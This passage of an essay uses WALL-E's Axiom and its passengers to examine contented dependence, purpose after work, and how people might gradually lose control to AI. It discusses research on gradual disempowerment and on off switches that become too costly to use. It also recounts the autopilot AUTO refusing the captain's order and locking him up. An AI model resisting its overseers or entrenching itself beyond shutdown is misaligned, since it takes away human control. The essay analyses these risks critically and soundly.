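The novel is a good reason not to take people's acceptance of their lives as proof that they are treated well, but it can't show that the passengers' life is bad. The clones lose their organs and die young, which is bad for them on all three accounts of well-being, while the contented passengers live in comfort and nobody takes their organs.

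Russell's comments on machines are closer to the passengers' case. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, wondered whether conscious AI systems could be designed to be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell said that even this didn't seem right, because we wouldn't want to give a person "happy drugs" to make them a contented servant with no freedom. The passengers aren't servants, but they too have been made happy with a life they can't leave. If happiness wouldn't make servitude acceptable, the passengers' contentment can't settle whether their life is bad.

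Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, treats the loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward can make up for. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, until it seems irrational for anyone to decide for themselves. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for a person judged unable to make them. The comparison fits the Axiom, except that a court can end a conservatorship and the passengers have nobody to appeal to.

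Krook supports his claim by pointing to the defenders of slavery in the American South, who said that enslaved people were happy and so didn't need freedom. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a strong reason to distrust people who profit from somebody else's supposed contentment, including Buy n Large in its advertisements. But Douglass was correcting a false claim that enslaved people were happy, so his testimony doesn't show whether real contentment would make up for lost freedom. Krook avoids that question by arguing that captives cannot be truly happy.

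His other argument, which is more useful here, draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have wants about their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't. On this view, autonomy depends partly on being able to ask whether a desire is worth having. A contented passenger who switches her suit to blue gets what she wants, but nothing in her life has ever prompted her to ask whether she cares about the colour of her suit.

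In a 2009 paper on adaptive preferences, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued that others too readily use the idea to discount disabled people who say they are satisfied with their lives. The options people have growing up shape what they want, and this is true of the critics too. A passenger may simply like her chair. To show that her preference is suspect, a critic would need evidence about how she acquired it, such as the alphabet lesson or the hidden recording.

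### Parties and purpose

Russell told 80,000 Hours that a future in which humanity has lost its purpose would be a disaster, and mentioned it alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere. In the future he described, most people have very little autonomy, awareness or knowledge.

Wiblin was less worried. He expected people to hand over almost everything to AI within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. People might then keep learning out of curiosity, as many already study subjects they don't need for work, and AI could make the lessons highly entertaining. If they didn't want to study, they could throw parties or do whatever they found most fulfilling.

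The captain's evening with his computer shows the appeal of learning when there is no pay or exam involved, though he had gone years without asking questions.

Some historical evidence also suggests that free time alone doesn't make people curious. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that library borrowing had fallen by about half, even though most people there had far more time to read. But the villagers were also poor and had little hope of finding work, so their case is better evidence about unemployment than about secure leisure.

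Russell replied to Wiblin that what people find fulfilling is "highly culture dependent" and that there is no absolute standard. His example was the Incas, who he said dragged ropes of thorns across their tongues (the best-known images of this ritual are Maya). He doesn't expect people to develop scientific curiosity, or to take up painting or learned discussion, unless their society teaches them to value these things.

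That is a sensible reply to Wiblin, but it makes it harder for Russell to call the purposeless future a disaster. If culture determines what fulfils people, they could be brought up to be fulfilled by parties. He can't easily appeal to a higher standard, because he says in the same interview that he doesn't believe in objective moral truth. He could still say that the future would be a disaster by the standards of people alive now, who don't want their descendants to end up like that. This is a good reason for us to avoid building the Axiom, but a weaker reason for telling the contented passengers, centuries later, that their lives have gone wrong.

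### Games worth playing

Two recent books defend a life without work, and both authors worry about passive leisure. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that work makes most people miserable and that we should hasten its end. Sean Carroll, introducing Danaher on his podcast (*John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia*, Preposterous Universe), said the argument was that automation will put us all out of work and that this is "awesome".

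But Danaher also warns that automation could distract people, undermine their autonomy and turn them into "moral patients", passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything themselves. The contented passengers fit this description. Someone can therefore look forward to the end of work and still object to life on the Axiom.

His remedy is for people to spend their time inventing and playing games and exploring virtual worlds. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, explains that these worlds include more than simulations like the one in *The Matrix*, and that he expects ordinary ethics to apply in them with few changes. The idea draws heavily on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." For example, a golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but chooses to use a club.

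The Axiom's passengers already have virtual golf, and they are tired of it. Games alone evidently don't prevent passivity. They would have to demand skill, and the players would need a reason to keep improving. Carroll similarly asks whether people would really do the wonderful things that leisure allows.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a more extreme future in which people develop superintelligent AI safely and govern it well, so that human effort is no longer needed for practical purposes. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality". The book's web page includes the question of what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure it chases.

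Bostrom argues that being out of work isn't a sign of failure. According to Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), he points out that we don't pity retired people or children for not having jobs. Both examples are fair, but neither describes a whole life without work, which is what the passengers have. Retired people have skills and memories from earlier in life, and children are usually preparing for something.

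Bostrom is uneasy about what would happen to people's characters. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that practical necessities such as earning the rent work like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. Without them, he asked, would we become "contented pleasure blobs"? The Independent quotes a starker version, in which perfect technology leaves people either "bored out of our minds" or transformed into passive minds with an artificial sense of contentment. The film's passengers are bored, but if they were content, they would be the blobs Bostrom describes.

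In another review of the book, Chace distinguishes two kinds of redundancy to explain why the boredom might be hard to escape. In shallow redundancy, machines do the jobs, but people can still lead meaningful lives through creative work and hobbies. In deep redundancy, even hobbies and parenting seem pointless because machines do them better. The redundancy on the Axiom looks deep but is shallow, because John and Mary can have fun in the pool once they notice it, and the captain enjoys learning about dancing even though the computer already has all the information.

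Bostrom calls his main remedy artificial purpose. The Independent gives his example of climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do but many people find meaningful. On the Axiom, this might mean building a climbing wall and programming the hoverchairs not to carry anyone up it. The robots would have to withhold some help, like the parent in Russell's shoelace example, but the passengers could choose whether to climb and stop if they hated it.

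He also considers people who can redesign their own minds. Chace notes that they could escape despair at being useless by changing how they feel. They would be content, like the Axiom's passengers, but they would have chosen to be, which the toddlers in the ship's nursery never get to do. Elster's adaptive preferences exclude wants that people deliberately cultivate, and someone who studied the alternatives, chose contentment and kept the power to change her mind would have a good answer to anyone who pitied her.

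## How closely does the film match the ways people might lose control to AI?

Recent work on how people might lose control to AI gives reasons to doubt four of the film's assumptions. The first is that the ship will always feed its passengers, who depend on it even when they are content. The others are that people hand over their tasks for comfort, that one person keeps both formal authority and a working override, and that recovery is quick once people want it.

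### Comfort or competition

The Axiom's first passengers left Earth because rubbish had buried it, but once aboard they let robots do everything for them because it was comfortable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect competition to be a stronger force than comfort. Most of the paper is about national security, but a short section describes how people could lose control to AI without any machine seizing it. Companies first give AI their emails and paperwork, then whole projects and departments, and eventually supply chains too large for anyone to manage. A company that keeps people in charge falls behind, and once business moves at the speed of AI, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched. People give up authority without meaning to, because each decision saves time or money.

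CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer whose boss likes the workers and doesn't want to fire them. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers more cheaply, and most customers only want the cheapest hammer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the boss's feelings make so little difference. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both keep their workers. If only one automates, it earns 15 and the other earns nothing. If both automate, they cut prices and earn 8 each. Each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does (15 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 0), so both automate and end up poorer than if neither had. Customers get cheaper hammers, but neither owner gains any comfort.

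The remedy depends on the cause. A passenger who is tired of her chair can try to get out of it, but a hammer maker can't safely keep its workers unless its competitors do too. That requires an industry-wide rule. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions strikes in the creative industries, where unions demanded rules on the use of AI. The agreement that Hollywood's writers won in 2023 covered all the major studios, so accepting it didn't put any studio at a disadvantage to the others. But it couldn't bind people who make videos outside the studio system.

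Comfort still explains some of what people hand over today. In Anthropic's 2026 study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found risks of disempowerment far more often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in those about software. Competition doesn't force anyone to let a chatbot write to their partner. But a company that gave Claude all its programming and liked the results might hardly register in the study, so the study can't show whether comfort or competition moves more work to AI.

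Sharma and colleagues also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the mixed teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well.

The change could also be abrupt. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how firms combine people and machines. In one case, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. In the other, every firm is already all human or all machine, and the human firms disappear once AI production becomes cheaper. Those firms could look healthy until shortly before that point, so a government waiting for early signs of trouble might not see any.

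### Why would anyone feed the passengers?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, businesses and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function.

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them just by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Most businesses therefore have to hire people and please customers. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to educate the population.

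Suppose that schooling a child costs the government 10 and raises what she later produces by 50 (these figures are invented). If the government taxes output at 30%, it gets back 15, a gain of 5. Now suppose AI can do most of the same work, so her schooling adds only 20 to output. The government then gets back 6, a loss of 4. It might still pay for her schooling because parents vote or because its ministers care about children.

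Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over the complicated work as well. Strikes would then give workers little leverage. A government with automated police and soldiers would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would weaken their skills before AI took those jobs.

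The losses would spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might restrain them. Rising wages wouldn't rule this out. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by Korinek and Suh's work, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

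Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. This is close to life on the Axiom. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in an apparently wealthy economy. Entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant moods might remain plentiful because AI can supply them cheaply, so people in the passengers' position could still have their screens but struggle to get food.

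Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worse outcome to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. But a farmer feeds cattle because he can sell them, and the Axiom's passengers have nothing to offer in return. They eat because Buy n Large programmed its robots to serve them and because nobody else wants the ship's energy. In this respect, the robots' rigid obedience protects them. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect obedience to be enough in a competitive economy, where each AI system could follow its instructions and the combined result could still be bad for people. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, a much bleaker forecast than the film's.

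### Could people keep their share?

Rich countries already support many people who don't work, including retired and severely disabled people, so institutions have reasons besides economic usefulness to provide for people. But working taxpayers pay for much of that support, and the people who receive it can vote. Institutions would face a harder test if almost nobody worked and a government could safely ignore the voters.

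People could also live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership is a weak guarantee during rapid change. They cite Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, however, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can lose access to food.

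Government payments have a different weakness. A government that relies on taxes needs its citizens to work, but if it instead hands out the profits of AI, it has leverage over them. A worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while someone who lives entirely on government payments would have no income if the payments stopped.

Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their people to pay taxes, and that states run largely by AI could turn out similarly. The comparison is reasonable but disputed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its citizens still work and pay taxes. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier histories and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Strong institutions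 may therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, at least if it still depends on them partly.

### Would nobody resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* treat people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. The Luddites smashed machines that threatened English textile workers in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to provoke organized opposition too, especially because many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. He also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's labour protections might cushion the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party could control how companies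 deploy AI.

His criticism applies even more strongly to the film. The Axiom's passengers live under AUTO for nearly 700 years, and the film shows no sign that any of them ever rebelled. Secrecy makes this a little easier to believe, because people can't resist an order they have never heard of, whereas real workers would know that they had lost their jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates both of Jedlička's points. It suggests that governments could use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it became effective. It also warns that countries that limit AI might become weaker than those that don't, so the people of the most powerful economies could end up with the least influence. Jedlička acknowledges the argument about unrest but thinks the paper gives conflict too little attention.

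His examples suggest that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, though they don't show that resistance would succeed, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing when they explain why people's bargaining power could shrink. Their claim that the loss would be "global and permanent" needs much more support, because one large country finding a workable alternative would disprove it.

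### A switch that nobody can afford to use

The captain beats AUTO by flipping one switch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an off switch is often an effective safeguard, particularly for a system that runs on known equipment. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of how safeguards might fail and gives no numerical estimate of the risk. In one failure it describes, an organization has the legal authority and physical means to shut down an AI system but finds it very hard to do so because hospitals, banks or supply chains depend on the system and nothing can replace it.

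Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on a power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense harm. They expect switching off AI to keep getting more harmful as people come to rely on it for their livelihoods.

Another invented example shows how an off switch could become useless without breaking. Suppose an AI system does 10 units of harm a year and its owners look five years ahead. Leaving it on would do 50 units of harm, so if switching it off would do only 20, they should switch it off. Now suppose the system's yearly harm stays the same, but growing dependence on it raises the harm from switching it off by 20% a year. After five years, switching it off would do 49.8 units of harm, just under 50. After six years it would do 59.7, and owners who look five years ahead will leave the system running even though the switch still works.

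A backup that halved the losses from switching off would give the owners nearly four more years in which using the switch made sense. But those losses would still eventually exceed the harm unless the owners also expanded the backup as their dependence grew.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether they can see what the system is doing
- whether they can trace the danger to its source
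- whether somebody has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the right parts
- how many important functions depend on the system
- whether an independent backup exists

Several things make it easier for the captain to regain control. AUTO is a single machine attached to the bridge, its mutiny is obvious, and its switch is within reach. AUTO locks him up despite his formal authority, but he can still use the switch without AUTO's agreement. Most importantly, the rest of the ship keeps working when AUTO is off. If AUTO had also controlled the air supply, the captain could have won the fight and still been unable to turn AUTO off safely.

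The captain's switch also controls only one autopilot, while the chief executive sent Directive A113 to the autopilots of a whole fleet. Real AI services can also run as multiple copies in several countries. Stopping one copy would end the danger only if the others depended on it or somebody could stop them too.

### Wanting to go back

The Axiom lands almost as soon as the captain defeats AUTO. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people's ability to reverse a delegation in practice is what matters, not their right to do so. People may keep that right but lose the knowledge, resources or organization they would need to manage without the machines.

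They also call a loss of control permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that. The Axiom fits this warning well. In 2800, after 690 years under AUTO, an observer would probably have called the passengers' condition permanent, but they regained control in 2805. They still had a way back because Buy n Large had left the plant probes, the holo-detector and the manual switch in place.

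People's abilities are harder to preserve without use. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for when an organization maintains its output by weakening the skills, checking and apprenticeships it needs for reliable work later. Its results look fine while the machines work, but the weakened skills become a problem when people have to take over.

Even after a country decides to recover a skill, the time it needs depends on how many experts are left to teach it. Suppose the country needs 100,000 people who can do a certain job unaided, and each expert can train two others in five years. If everyone who finishes then starts teaching, the number of experts triples every five years. A country with 1,000 experts would have 81,000 after 20 years and more than enough after 25. A country with only ten would need 45 years. These figures are optimistic because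 they assume that nobody retires and that every trainee is willing to teach.

The Axiom's passengers arrive on Earth unable to farm and barely able to stand, which is why half of a test audience expected them to die. But their robots come with them and keep helping, so they never face the full consequences of their dependence. Anyone who gave up AI because it had become dangerous would have no such help. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that if nobody practises the skills and something goes wrong, there may be no human who can fix it, so people would have to rely on the machines to repair themselves.

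Competition could also slow recovery. The captain can turn his ship around without worrying about competitors, but a company that put people back in charge might lose customers, and a country that did so might fall behind its enemies. Even if they all wanted to make the change, each might wait for the others to go first.

Preparation would make a return to human control more practical. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, retained human expertise and tested procedures for taking over. Mitchell suggests "strategic friction", or building in points where a person has to stop and take part in the work. These measures take time and money, so competition would push companies to drop them unless a regulator or customer insisted on them.

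### No malice and no single decision

Despite these differences, the film captures some things that the usual story of a machine takeover leaves out. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer decides to exterminate humanity. On the Axiom, nobody wishes the passengers harm, and even AUTO is only carrying out an order. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that people could lose control without AI plotting to take it, because companies, governments and individuals would each have reasons to use more AI.

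The film is only half right about how people might begin to lose control to AI. The passengers' dependence grew without anyone choosing the result. Their chairs, for example, were first meant to help elderly relatives, and then everyone used them. But the passengers lost control of the ship through one man's order in 2110. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, people instead become "passengers in an autonomous economy" through many small decisions, each of which made sense at the time. It would be hard to blame that kind of loss on one villain, and no single switch would reverse it.

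The captain is the film's best match for current arguments about losing control to AI. He has the title and makes the morning announcements, but the ship runs without him. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians in a similar position, who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections would continue, and people would officially remain in charge.

Britain's monarchy shows that an office can keep its ceremonies after losing its power, since the King still formally approves every law Parliament passes. But monarchs lost much of their power in open conflict, including a civil war and the execution of Charles I in 1649, so their history is weak evidence that rulers give up power without noticing.

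The captain discovers that he has no real authority when AUTO refuses his order. The politicians Kulveit describes may not find out that they have lost theirs, because someone who asks AI what to do and then does it may never give an order that the machines would refuse.
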